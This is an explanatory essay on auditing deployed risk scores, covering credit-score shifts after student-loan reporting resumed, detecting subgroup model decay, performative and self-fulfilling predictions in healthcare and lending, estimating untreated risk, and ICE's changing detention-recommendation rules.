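Among student-loan borrowers with a payment due in early 2025, those under 30 were the least likely to be behind, while at least one in four was behind in every age group over 40. But young people who fell behind seem to have lost more points. Kelley Blue Book quotes a FICO executive who says that, of about two million people with car loans and a newly reported student-loan delinquency, one in five lost at least 100 points, compared with nearly 30% of those aged 18 to 29.

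Delinquency also varied by state. In Mississippi, 44.6% of borrowers with a payment due were behind, compared with 13.7% in Illinois. The New York Fed's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) looked at the 3.6 million people who defaulted between October 2025 and March 2026. They were 38.9 years old on average, 2.5 years older than people who defaulted before the pandemic, and more likely to live in the South. About three-quarters had not been behind on a student loan in 2019, and many of those had no payment due that year.

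The New York Fed does not break these figures down by race, which credit files do not record. In older data from Georgetown University, 23% of residents in mostly Black zip codes had student loans, compared with 17% in mostly Hispanic ones and 14% in mostly White ones. Default rates in the data were also higher in mostly Black areas. Hiding late payments and later reporting them again may therefore both have moved Black borrowers' scores more than White borrowers'. To test this, an auditor would need a lender's records linked to borrowers' self-reported race.

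### Whether these borrowers became riskier on other loans

In a section of Kelley Blue Book's article headed "Scores Changed. Risk Didn't.", Jonathan Smoke, chief economist at Kelley Blue Book's parent company, says that many people with new subprime scores are still paying their car loans on time. The FICO executive, Shams Blanc, replies that the scores revealed risk that had been hidden for years.

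Later data show that many people who fell behind on student loans were also behind on other loans. Among people who had recently defaulted on student loans, the New York Fed found that nearly 40% of those with a car loan were behind on it in early 2026, as were 56% of those with a credit card and 20% of those with a mortgage. All three rates were far above their 2019 levels. Among the larger group who had fallen behind on a student loan in the past year, FICO found delinquency rates of 20.2% on car loans, 30.4% on credit cards and 15.4% on mortgages.

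These figures support Blanc over the headline, but they don't answer the auditor's question. People who lose their jobs tend to miss several kinds of payment, so a group selected for missing one will probably miss more of the others too. An auditor could instead compare people with equal scores, by taking everyone who scored 580 in April 2025, separating those whose scores had just fallen because of a student loan from those with other blemishes, and counting missed car payments over the following year. If the two groups missed payments equally often, the return of reporting would have made the score stand for the same risk in both groups again. If the student-loan group missed fewer, a score that used to understate their risk would now overstate it. Neither the New York Fed nor FICO gives this comparison.

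Some evidence suggests that the student-loan group will do better on car loans. Among people with both a credit card and a student loan between 2024 and 2026, 21.3% fell at least 90 days behind on the student loan and 14.0% on the card. FICO suggests that many had made no payments since 2020, or ever, and did not know how to pay or saw no penalty for not paying. Someone who missed a payment out of confusion may be a good risk for a car loan. But repayment can create new risk. In FICO's survey, 56% of people with student loans to repay said repayment had made them rely more on cards and other loans to keep up with their bills.

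### Ranking borrowers and estimating their risk

Critics call the rise in credit scores during the pandemic "credit-score inflation." Wolf Street's *Deep-Subprime & Subprime Auto Loans Miraculously Cleaned up by Credit-Score Inflation* (2022) argues that forbearance raised scores by cleaning up people's credit files, and that lenders who relied on those scores would underestimate the chance of default.

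FICO answered an earlier version of this charge before the pandemic, in *Are FICO Scores "Artificially Inflated?"* It argues that its score ranks borrowers and was never a fixed estimate of risk. People who score 660 should default less often than people who score 620 at the same moment, but the default rate at either score can change with unemployment, house prices or looser lending. In FICO's illustration, ten borrowers repay for each one who does not at 660, and three repay for each one who does not at 620. FICO's later post, *'FICO Drift'*, confirms that the odds of repayment at a given score peaked early in the pandemic and then fell back, while high scorers remained much safer than low scorers.

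Its competitor, VantageScore, makes a similar case. *The Dangerous Myth of "Credit Score Inflation"* (2023) separates the movement of people between score bands from changes in the default rate within a band. It reports that people scored in September 2020 went on to default less often than people with the same scores in 2017 or 2018. This is evidence against simple score inflation, since forbearance and stimulus payments at first lowered the risk at each score as well as raising the scores. Both companies have an interest in defending the scores they sell, but their distinction is sound.

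An accurate ranking is not enough for a lender with a fixed cutoff. The bank in the earlier example should lend only when the chance of repayment exceeds 84%. At odds of ten to one, 91% of borrowers at 660 repay, so lending to them is profitable. If a recession halves the odds at every score, only 83% of them repay. The ranking is as good as before, since borrowers at 620 have become riskier too, but a bank that keeps its cutoff at 660 will now make loans it should refuse. FICO accepts this point, and advises lenders to track the odds and move their cutoffs when necessary.

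Unequal changes can damage the ranking as well. Suppose that 7% of the invented lender's borrowers at 660 default, with or without student loans. At 680, the pooled rate is 5.9%, so the score still seems to rank people correctly. But student-loan borrowers at 680 default at a rate of 8%, which makes them riskier than borrowers at 660. With a cutoff of 670, the lender accepts them and refuses safer people at 660. FICO cites the K-S statistic to support a claim that a score ranks people well. This statistic is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of defaulters and the share of non-defaulters who fall below that score. An auditor who calculated it for all borrowers together could easily miss this reversal.

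### Finding affected groups that nobody thought to check

The lender could find its problem because it compared borrowers with and without student loans. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method for auditors who do not know which groups to compare. It takes two sets of data, such as records from two years or two hospitals, and searches for a group in which the model's errors have increased.

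The auditor first chooses the smallest group worth investigating, such as 5% of the population, and the largest tolerable rise in errors. Write Z₀(x) for the model's average error among people with characteristics x in the old data, and Z₁(x) for its average error among such people in the new data. E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new populations. For any group A, the rise in error is

E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A] + (E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A]).

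The term before the plus sign measures concept shift (the researchers call it outcome shift), in which the model makes more errors about people with the same characteristics. The term in parentheses measures covariate shift, in which the group comes to include more people the model already predicted badly. If the lender approves everyone at 680 and counts each default as an error, its error rate for student-loan borrowers rises from 5% to 8%. All three percentage points are concept shift, because the borrowers' recorded characteristics have not changed.

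A search through enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance, so SHIFT uses part of the data to find a suspicious group and the rest to test it. If the rise in errors also appears in the test data, SHIFT tests whether a shift in one variable, or in a small set of them, could explain the rise to within the tolerance. It flags every candidate that the data cannot rule out, so a flag marks a possible cause for a person to investigate.

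Singh and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. The developers had trained it at an academic hospital, and its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average at a safety-net hospital, which serves many poorer patients. SHIFT identified a group making up 42% of the safety-net hospital's patients for whom covariate shift had cut accuracy by 15.4%. The leading explanation for both kinds of shift was the number of emergency department visits, which the researchers found the two hospitals extracted differently from their records. After they corrected this difference, SHIFT no longer found a significant loss of accuracy from covariate shift in any group. If the hospital had retrained the model instead, it might never have noticed the faulty input.

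SHIFT can miss real shifts, so a clean result is weaker evidence than an alarm. In simulations with 8,000 records from each population, it detected a real concept shift in a subgroup 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for the two rival methods. The auditor also sets a tolerance, and at five percentage points, which the researchers used in one simulation, the rise in defaults from 5% to 8% would not trigger an alarm. SHIFT can search only for groups that the recorded variables describe. If a lender didn't record student loans, SHIFT might find only a rough substitute, such as younger borrowers with little credit history, or nothing at all.

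### When the outcome loses its meaning

Calibration checks and SHIFT both assume that the recorded outcome still represents what the institution cares about. Gui (2026) argues in *When the Target Domain Changes* that this assumption is becoming doubtful for English tests such as TOEFL and IELTS. Universities use these tests to judge whether applicants can cope with academic work in English, and applicants take them without help. Many students now use AI to summarize readings, translate, and draft and revise essays. Gui calls it "AI-mediated construct drift" when AI changes the communication skills students need but the test, and the way universities interpret it, still reflect unaided work.

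The hospital algorithm had a similar mismatch between the cost it predicted and patients' health needs, but that mismatch existed from the start. An English test may have suited university work well when its developers designed it, then become less suitable as the work changed.

Routine checks can miss this. Examiners may agree on marks as closely as ever, and scores may still match those on other English tests, because those tests also measure unaided work. A calibration check could miss it too if a university used grades in supervised written exams as its outcome. Test scores might predict those grades well while becoming less and less useful for predicting how students would do in the rest of their courses. Finding the problem requires studying what students actually do. Gui recommends surveys of real assignments and of each institution's AI rules, along with experiments in which the same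 students do similar tasks without AI, with a standard assistant, and with freer access.

Gui's paper is a conceptual argument without new data, so we can't yet tell from it how large the drift is. Gui calls construct drift a hypothesis, and cites earlier studies in which English scores predicted academic results only modestly, and differently across subjects and levels of study. Scores from unaided tests still support a narrower claim, that a person can do certain academic tasks in English without help. Students need that ability to notice when an AI summary is wrong.

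Updating the tests could make them unfair in a new way. Universities usually require them only from applicants who are not native English speakers. If testers added tasks such as checking sources or spotting claims that an AI made up, international students would have to prove skills that native speakers also need but don't have to prove. Gui therefore proposes to separate general AI skill from English ability, and to state on each score report what help the test-taker was allowed.

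## Separating the effects of decisions from changes in people

Once an institution acts on a score, the outcomes it records partly reflect its own decisions. If fewer patients with Ruth's score are admitted than last year, we can't tell from the admission figures whether their health improved or nurses visited more of them.

This problem is an example of performative prediction, a term that Juan Perdomo and other machine learning researchers introduced in 2020. Kehrenberg and colleagues trace the term to the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" performs an act instead of describing one. Some predictions make themselves wrong. If a navigation app sends a concert crowd down the road it predicts will be fastest, that road jams. Other predictions help to bring about what they predict. For example, a bank may charge people more interest because it expects them to default, and the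 higher payments cause some of them to default. People may also change their payment patterns to suit a lender's model. In the simplest case, called outcome performativity, the prediction prompts an action that changes the outcome. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them, and Ruth's score works in the same way.

### How a change in treatment changes the observed rate

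Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, show that a model can lose its fairness after launch even if the people it scores stay exactly the same. They give each person two possible outcomes, Y⁰ without treatment and Y¹ with it. D is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for everyone else, so the recorded outcome is

Y = (1 − D)Y⁰ + DY¹.

Now take people who are alike in everything that affects both their treatment and their outcome. Among them, treatment is as good as random, so the average of DY¹ is the chance of treatment multiplied by the treated risk. The same reasoning applies to the other term. If p is the chance of treatment, then

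observed rate = (1 − p) × untreated risk + p × treated risk.

The formula assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Mishler and Dalmasso also hold the population fixed, including each person's risk with and without treatment, so that only p can change.

Suppose a health service covers groups A and B, with 1,000 people in each. In both groups, a model flags 500 people for care, and 30% of them would have an emergency admission without it. Care halves that risk to 15%. The other 500 people have a risk of 10% and get no care. After launch, care reaches 80% of the flagged people in A but only 20% of those in B, perhaps because B has fewer clinics. The observed rates among flagged people are

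A: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 15% = 18%

B: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 15% = 27%.

| | Flagged | Admissions among flagged | Admissions among others | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either group, before any care | 500 | 150 (30%) | 50 | 150/200 = 75% | 350/800 = 44% |
| A, after launch | 500 | 90 (18%) | 50 | 90/140 = 64% | 410/860 = 48% |
| B, after launch | 500 | 135 (27%) | 50 | 135/185 = 73% | 365/815 = 45% |

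The last two columns give rates for the model's flags because Mishler and Dalmasso apply fairness criteria to the prediction, not to the treatment that follows. Before launch, the model satisfied equalized odds and had equal predictive values, which is the sufficiency criterion applied to the flags. After launch, it meets neither criterion. It now seems to miss 36% of the emergencies in A and 27% in B, but only because care prevented 60 admissions among the people it had flagged in A and 15 among those it had flagged in B.

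Demographic parity is unaffected because it does not depend on outcomes and the model still flags half of each group. An auditor who checked only the flags would find no change, even though care reaches four times as many people in A. Applying demographic parity to the care itself would reveal the gap.

Mishler and Dalmasso demonstrate the effect with simulated loan applicants. In one group, 80% have high incomes, and in the other, 60% do. The outcome is whether an applicant buys a home. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants and 80% of high-income ones do. A loan multiplies their odds of buying by ten, which raises these chances to 81% and 98%. At first, lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants and 80% of high-income ones.

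The first model uses only income and has equal predictive values in the two groups. Loan officers then approve more of the applicants in the poorer group who were predicted not to buy a home, raising their approval rate by up to about 60 percentage points. By the formula, if loan officers approve 30% of these applicants, then 45% become homeowners, so the negative prediction is right 55% of the time. If they approve 90%, then 76% become homeowners and the prediction is right only 24% of the time. In the other group, it is still right 55% of the time.

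The second model is based on a random number, so its error rates are equal across the two groups only because it contains no information. Loan officers then start to approve more of the applicants it favors in the poorer group, raising their approval rate by up to about 32 points. As a result, the random number begins to predict who will own a home. The model's false positive and false negative rates fall in the poorer group and stay the same in the other, which breaks equalized odds.

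In both simulations, the fairness measure gets worse as more people in the poorer group become homeowners. A growing gap in error rates is therefore weak evidence of harm, although these cases are invented and we cannot infer from them how often this happens in practice.

As a remedy, Mishler and Dalmasso propose counterfactual fairness criteria, which replace the recorded outcome with the outcome each person would have had without treatment. Counterfactual equalized odds requires the model to flag the same share of each group among people who would have the outcome if untreated, and the same share of each group among people who would not. In the example, the model flags 75% of the first set of people and 44% of the second in both groups, before and after launch. These rates can change if people's health changes, but not because p changes.

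### Recalibrating to the observed rates

Suppose an analyst at the health service recalibrates the scores of flagged people to match the observed rates of 18% in group A and 27% in group B. The service offers care to anyone who scores 25% or above. Flagged people in A now fall below the threshold and lose their care, although their untreated risk is the same as B's. If everyone flagged in B now gets care, admissions among flagged people rise from 90 to 150 in A and fall from 135 to 75 in B, so the total stays at 225. Scores that estimated untreated risk would be 30% in both groups, so everyone flagged would qualify for care and the total would fall to 150.

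If the analyst recalibrates again the next year, A's score becomes 30% and B's becomes 15%, so care moves back to A. The year after that, it returns to B. No score is stable under this rule, because a score below 25% leads to an observed rate of 30%, and a score of 25% or more leads to a rate of 15%.

Kehrenberg and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit for the data that its own use produces. Perdomo's group proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model when εβ/γ is less than 1, where ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β how sensitive the training is to changes in the data, and γ how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) restates this condition. A hard threshold can break it, because a tiny change in the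 score may change whether a person receives the treatment.

A stable model is also not necessarily good. If the health service raised its threshold to 35%, a score of 30% would be stable and perfectly calibrated, but nobody would get care. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish stability from performative optimality, which requires the lowest possible error on the data that the model itself produces. In general, neither implies the other. Even a performatively optimal model minimizes only prediction error, which does not necessarily minimize admissions.

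### Predictions that make themselves come true

In the radiotherapy example of van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital withdrew treatment from the patients who benefited from it, but its model still ranked patients well. To see why, suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones. Sixty of the patients with slow-growing tumors survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40 survive that long with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

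The usual measure of ranking, or discrimination, is the AUC. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. After the hospital withdraws radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumors, 20 more of them die and the AUC rises to 0.71.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after launch. They prove that this always happens when a treatment harms nobody and doctors reserve it for patients with a good prognosis. When doctors instead give a treatment that helps everyone to the patients at highest risk, the AUC always falls, because the treatment brings those patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's. Ruth's visits are meant to work this way. Both results hold however well the model ranked patients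 before launch. In the researchers' numerical experiments, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even without extreme treatment effects.

Their table of cases shows when a change in the AUC means harm:

| Who gets treatment after launch | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
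| People with a good predicted outcome | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| People at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| People at high risk | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The reasoning in the table holds because only one group's treatment changes. If everyone had radiotherapy before deployment, patients with a good prognosis keep it and their survival stays the same. The AUC can then rise only if the other patients do worse.

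A calibration check would have caught the harm in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survived. The theorem on calibration generalizes this. If a model is calibrated both before and after launch, the old and new observed rates must be equal for each kind of patient. By Mishler and Dalmasso's formula, the difference between those rates is

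(new p − old p) × (treated risk − untreated risk).

This is zero only if treatment did not change or had no effect. In either case, the model made no difference to outcomes.

It would be dangerous for the hospital to then recalibrate the model by lowering the prediction for fast-growing tumors to 20%. The model would then be well calibrated and rank patients better than it did at first, but using it would deny patients with fast-growing tumors an effective treatment.

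*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, and its model puts stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure below that cutoff. Fewer of them may then survive because they never get ECMO. Even if better ECMO would now save many of them, the hospital's data would not show it.

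*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that predictions used to refuse treatment obstruct learning even when they don't change whether a patient survives. Some patients refused ECMO would have died anyway, so the prediction affects only how they die. But the hospital cannot tell these patients from those ECMO would have saved.

The theorems cover only the simplest setting, with two kinds of patients whose mix stays the same. In practice, many kinds of patients share a score, and changes in their outcomes can cancel out. If nurses stop visiting people who live alone and start visiting people who live with family, admissions may rise in the first group and fall by the same amount in the second. The score would stay calibrated even though the change had harmed some patients and helped others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend their table only for looking back at a model that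 an institution launched without proper evaluation.

### Estimating risk without treatment

Suppose the observed rate in group A later rises from 18% to 24%. Any one of three changes could produce exactly this rise: care now reaches 40% of flagged people instead of 80%, their untreated risk has risen from 30% to 40%, or care now cuts that risk by a quarter instead of half. An auditor can confirm or rule out the first by counting how many people received care, but has to estimate untreated risk to separate the other two.

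The simplest method is to look only at people who went untreated, but they may differ from the people who got care. Suppose a practice flags 1,000 patients, half of whom live alone and half with family. Without nurse visits, 40% of those living alone and 20% of those living with family would have an emergency admission, or 30% overall. Nurses visit 80% of the people living alone and 20% of the others. That leaves 100 unvisited people living alone, with 40 admissions, and 400 living with family, with 80 admissions. Their combined admission rate is 120 out of 500, or 24%, which is lower than the 30% expected if nobody were visited.

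Weighting by treatment probability corrects for this. Each untreated person counts 1/(1 − p) times, where p is the chance of treatment for people like them. An unvisited person living alone counts five times, and one living with family counts 1.25 times. The weighted number of admissions is 40 × 5 + 80 × 1.25 = 300 out of 1,000, which is the correct 30%.

This method requires a record of everything that affects both treatment and outcome. If the practice does not record who lives alone, the auditor has no way to know that 24% is too low. The method also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of going untreated. If nurses visited everyone who lived alone, the auditor could not use weighting to estimate that group's untreated risk. A strictly enforced threshold creates the same problem for everyone above it.

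Doubly robust estimation adds a second model, which predicts the untreated outcome from people's characteristics. The auditor starts with its predictions, then uses the weights to correct them for its errors among untreated people. Suppose this second model wrongly puts the untreated risk of people living alone at 35%. It predicts 175 admissions among all 500 of them and 35 among the 100 who had no visit, but 40 of those 100 went to hospital. Each untreated person has a weight of five, so the five extra admissions add 25 to the estimate, bringing it to the correct total of 200. The estimate is right if either the outcome model or the treatment probabilities are right, but it still requires complete records and some untreated people of every kind.

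*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) recommends this method for testing models of untreated risk. A valid model would score poorly on the standard test against recorded outcomes, because its predictions look too high for the people whom treatment helps. Testing only on untreated people can also mislead, because they are not typical.

In a randomized holdout, a lottery decides who goes without the action, so the institution doesn't need to know why people got treatment. The method assumes that staff follow the lottery, that treating other people does not affect those held out, and that the institution records outcomes equally well for everyone. The holdout also has to be large enough in each group. If the health service held out 50 flagged people in A, it would expect 15 admissions, but chance alone could easily produce 10 or 20. Untreated risk can also change,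 so the institution would need to repeat the holdout from time to time.

### What lenient judges reveal

Courts cannot easily randomize who is detained before trial, but many assign judges more or less at random. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses this assignment to estimate the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, in New York City. Detention is the treatment, so untreated risk is the chance of misconduct if the judge releases the defendant. The data cover 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013 and 268 judges.

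If one judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the untreated risk for all defendants. No judge did, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. Misconduct tended to be more common among the people whom lenient judges released, as one would expect if those judges release riskier defendants.

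The researchers estimated the risk at 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants when they fitted a flexible curve, and at 33.8% and 40.0% when they fitted a straight line. White defendants had a release rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants in the same courts at the same times. When the researchers used the risk estimates to compare defendants with the same potential for misconduct, at least 4.2 points of this gap remained.

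The method rests on three assumptions. The first is that judges are assigned at random within each court and period. New York uses a rota, and the researchers found no significant link between a judge's leniency and the recorded characteristics of the defendants. The second is that judges affect misconduct only through their release decisions. This can't be tested, but the researchers think it reasonable because bail judges handle only that decision. The third is that the trend continues up to a release rate of 100%. The researchers tested this by applying the method to misconduct predicted from defendants' records, for which they knew the true average, and the estimate came close to that average.

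They also calculated what the data could show without extrapolation. Of all white defendants, 20.4% had recorded misconduct after release, and judges detained another 23.3%. White defendants' untreated risk must lie between 20.4%, if none of the detained would have missed court or been arrested, and 43.7%, if all of them would have. For Black defendants, the range is 23.1% to 53.6%. If white risk is the estimated 34.6%, the racial gap between equally risky defendants would disappear only if Black risk were 51.6%, close to the top of its range.

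Even a correct estimate may measure the wrong thing if police are more likely to arrest Black people who commit a new offense. Arnold and colleagues found a similar level of discrimination when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) applied the method to a machine learning model that recommended which defendants to release. The model did not use race, yet it recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This accounted for 77% of the overall racial gap in its recommendations. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used random judge assignment to build algorithms that removed the gap and were also more accurate.

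An auditor can use the same approach wherever cases reach officials roughly at random and some officials act much more often than others. It would not work if every official strictly followed the score's threshold, because the rates at which they act would then barely differ.

### When refused people leave no outcome

Bail has selective labels, as lending does, because a detained defendant cannot miss a court date. The missing outcomes can make a model favor the group that the decision-maker was biased against. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a hiring manager who is biased against Black applicants and hires only the Black applicants who seem exceptional. The manager can see qualities that the data do not record, so the Black applicants who get jobs tend to be stronger than white employees with the same résumé. A model trained on employees' performance learns that Black applicants with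 a given résumé do better, and the more biased the manager was, the more the model favors them.

Retraining can also make a model's errors worse. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with an example, illustrated here with a bank. Everyone would repay, but nine in ten applicants have a trait that the model can ignore or count against them. With complete data, the best available model would ignore the trait. If the bank starts by counting it against applicants, it lends only to the tenth without the trait, all of whom repay. When the bank retrains the model on those loans, the new model counts the trait as heavily as it can. The applicants never react to the model, so the error comes entirely from the missing outcomes of rejected applicants.

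The paper's main contribution is a way to retrain when models change the population and some outcomes are missing. The lender uses actual repayment for the people it accepted. For each person it refused, it uses similar accepted applicants to calculate a range for the chance of repayment, then trains against the worst case in that range. Suppose 80% of accepted applicants with a certain record repay, and the chance of repayment changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between records. A refused applicant one unit away then has between a 65% and 95% chance of repaying. As the lender accepts different people over time, it has closer comparisons and the ranges narrow.

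Valdrighi and colleagues tested this in a lending simulation based on FICO data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds and a penalty for unequal approval scores between Black and white applicants. By the end, the range for refused applicants averaged about 16% to 24%. The resulting model came closer than any other method to the stable model trained on everyone's outcomes. Training only on accepted applicants did worse, and adding data from earlier rounds barely helped. A doubly robust method performed badly, probably because a hard cutoff gives refused applicants no chance of acceptance.

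The researchers prove that their method stays within a bounded distance of the stable model, but the proof assumes unlimited data, and a stable model may still be far from the best one. The lender must also know how quickly repayment changes between similar applicants. With a hard cutoff, the lender cannot learn this from accepted applicants alone. In one version of the experiment, the researchers estimated this rate of change from a small number of applicants accepted at random. A real lender could do the same by approving a few people it would otherwise refuse.

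Missing outcomes also limit what an auditor can conclude about alternatives to a model. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how much an auditor can still learn about the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

### Untestable assumptions and withheld help

Critics can object that counterfactual measures depend on assumptions that nobody can check. For example, no data can prove that a practice has recorded every reason for a visit. An institution could also choose the assumptions that make it look fair. Observed rates seem safer because they require only counting.

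But using observed rates to judge whether risk has changed also assumes that treatment has stayed the same. In the example of groups A and B, that assumption was false, and relying on it led to A losing its care. An auditor can make both kinds of assumption visible by reporting the observed rate, the estimated untreated risk, and the range that the data allow without further assumptions.

That range may be very wide. In group A, 100 flagged people went without care and 30 of them had an emergency admission. The untreated outcomes of the other 400 are unknown, so the untreated risk could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. In group B, only 100 untreated outcomes are unknown, so the range is 24% to 44%. If the auditor assumes that care never causes an admission, the lower ends rise to the observed admission rates, 18% in group A and 27% in group B. This assumption is uncertain, since emergency admissions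 rose slightly when Welsh practices introduced PRISM. For group A, a holdout may be the only convincing way to narrow the range.

The objection that holdouts deny people help for the sake of data is strongest when the institution already knows the treatment works. A hospital should not withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumors to find out how long they survive without it. It could estimate this from earlier trials instead.

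The objection is weaker when the benefits of help are uncertain, or when there are too few nurses to visit everyone. A lottery may then be fairer than visiting the patients who ask most insistently. The practice could give its sickest patients a 90% chance of a visit and others a 50% chance, then weight the results by these known probabilities. It would not have to guess why some people got visits, but it would learn less about the sickest patients because few of them would go without. In lending, randomization can give loans to people who would otherwise be refused. The lender loses money if they default, but the borrowers may be harmed too, since a default will damage their credit.

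Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial that withholds only the model, not treatment. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or practices can use the model, and the others treat patients as they think best. Comparing patient outcomes between the two groups shows whether the model helped. It does not measure patients' risk without treatment, because doctors without the model still treat some of their patients.

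## Tracking the rules and uses attached to a score

A score can represent the same risk as it did at launch but lead to a different result because someone has changed the rule that turns it into an action. Estimates of calibration and untreated risk can both miss this change, so an auditor needs a dated log of the rules to detect it.

Each entry in the log records one change and the day it took effect. The change may be to a threshold, a category label, a recommendation, the way staff override recommendations, or the list of people who use the score. For every entry, the auditor applies the written rule to the same few test cases, then looks up what happened to real people like them. If the health board had kept such a log, the entry for the day the manager raised the threshold to 60% would have shown that a patient scoring 50% had just lost the nurse's visits.

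The test cases should include full records as well as scores, because developers may also change how many points each fact about a person is worth.

### Four sets of rules for one detained man

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports immigrants, has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2012 to help decide whom to hold during deportation cases. It adds up points for a person's criminal record to give a public safety score, and points for family ties, housing and immigration history to give a flight risk score. It labels each score low, medium or high, then looks up the pair of labels in a table. The table originally gave one of four results: release, detention with the option of paying a bond, detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine". An officer agrees or disagrees with the result, and a supervisor makes the final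 decision.

Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained these tables through information requests and a lawsuit, and published them in *Manipulating Risk*. The tables are detailed enough to build a log for a hypothetical man who owns his home, has lived there for years with his child, a US citizen, and has two recent traffic offenses. He entered the country long before 2014, and the law does not require his detention. His flight risk is low under the rules of 2012, 2014 and 2015.

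| Rules from | Points for the traffic offenses | Public safety label | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 4 | Low (0 to 4) | Release |
| January 2014 | 4 | Medium (4 to 8) | Supervisor to determine |
| February 2015 | 0 | Low (0 to 3) | Release |
| June 2017 | 0, if unchanged | Low, if unchanged | Supervisor to determine or detention, never release |

The man's record is the same in every row. He became a "medium" risk in 2014 because ICE lowered the maximum score for a "low" label from 4 points to 3, and he became a "low" risk again in 2015 because ICE stopped counting most traffic offenses. The 2015 rules were much harsher on others, giving 14 flight risk points, enough by itself for a "high" label, to anyone who had entered without authorization since the start of 2014. The software also stopped recommending bond for anybody.

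ICE made the 2014 changes partly so that supervisors would override the software less often. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) found a similar sequence in the New York area in 2017. Supervisors overrode about 15% of recommendations for people with a low public safety risk in February and almost 40% in May. The rate dropped in June, when the software stopped recommending release. ICE had changed the software's recommendations to suit the supervisors, but someone who saw only the drop might conclude that the software had become more accurate.

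### What officers did when "release" disappeared

The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said it removed the release recommendation to fit an executive order on immigration enforcement, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). The change took effect on June 5, 2017. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured its effect with a regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions shortly before and after a date, assuming that nothing else affecting them changed abruptly then.

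Releases, either outright or on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The software now recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, although these recommendations now covered many more people. When officers did order a release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. Even before the change, officers overrode well over half of the software's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations.

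At the same time, ICE changed the flight risk scoring and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. Hausman therefore cannot say how much of the fall came from the missing recommendation and how much from the new scores. The data contain no demographic information, so nobody can tell from them whether the change affected some nationalities or races more than others.

An earlier court filing, *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), nearly does the recomputation an auditor should do. It follows people in New York whom the software labeled low risk on both scales. The two rows for 2017 below are the filing's totals before and after the change, minus its counts for the other years. People not counted in the last two columns had a bond set.

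| Date of decision | People | Software recommended release | Released | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 37% | 41% | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 71% | 54% | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 64% | 23% | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 73% | 42% | 58% |
| January 1 to June 5, 2017 | 155 | 95% | 20% | 79% |
| June 6 to December 31, 2017 | 89 | 0% | 2% | 96% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| January to September 2019 | 70 | 0% | 3% | 96% |

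ICE released 40% of these people over the whole period before the change and 3% afterward. But the release rate had already fallen to 20% in early 2017, while the software was still recommending release for nearly everyone in the group, so much of the drop came before the new software. The meaning of "low risk" also changed in 2014 and 2015, so the early rows describe somewhat different people from the later ones.

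The software did not usually recommend detention for this group after June 2017. In 2018 and 2019, it marked 206 of the 233 cases "supervisor to determine", and at least 96% of those people were detained without bond. Someone who saw only a log of the written recommendations would probably think supervisors were still weighing each case, so the log should also include the final decisions.

Official descriptions can be out of date too. After the 2017 change, an ICE spokesperson said the software could still make recommendations on bond, ABA Journal reported. In the New York data, it had not recommended bond in any of the 11,185 decisions since February 13, 2015.

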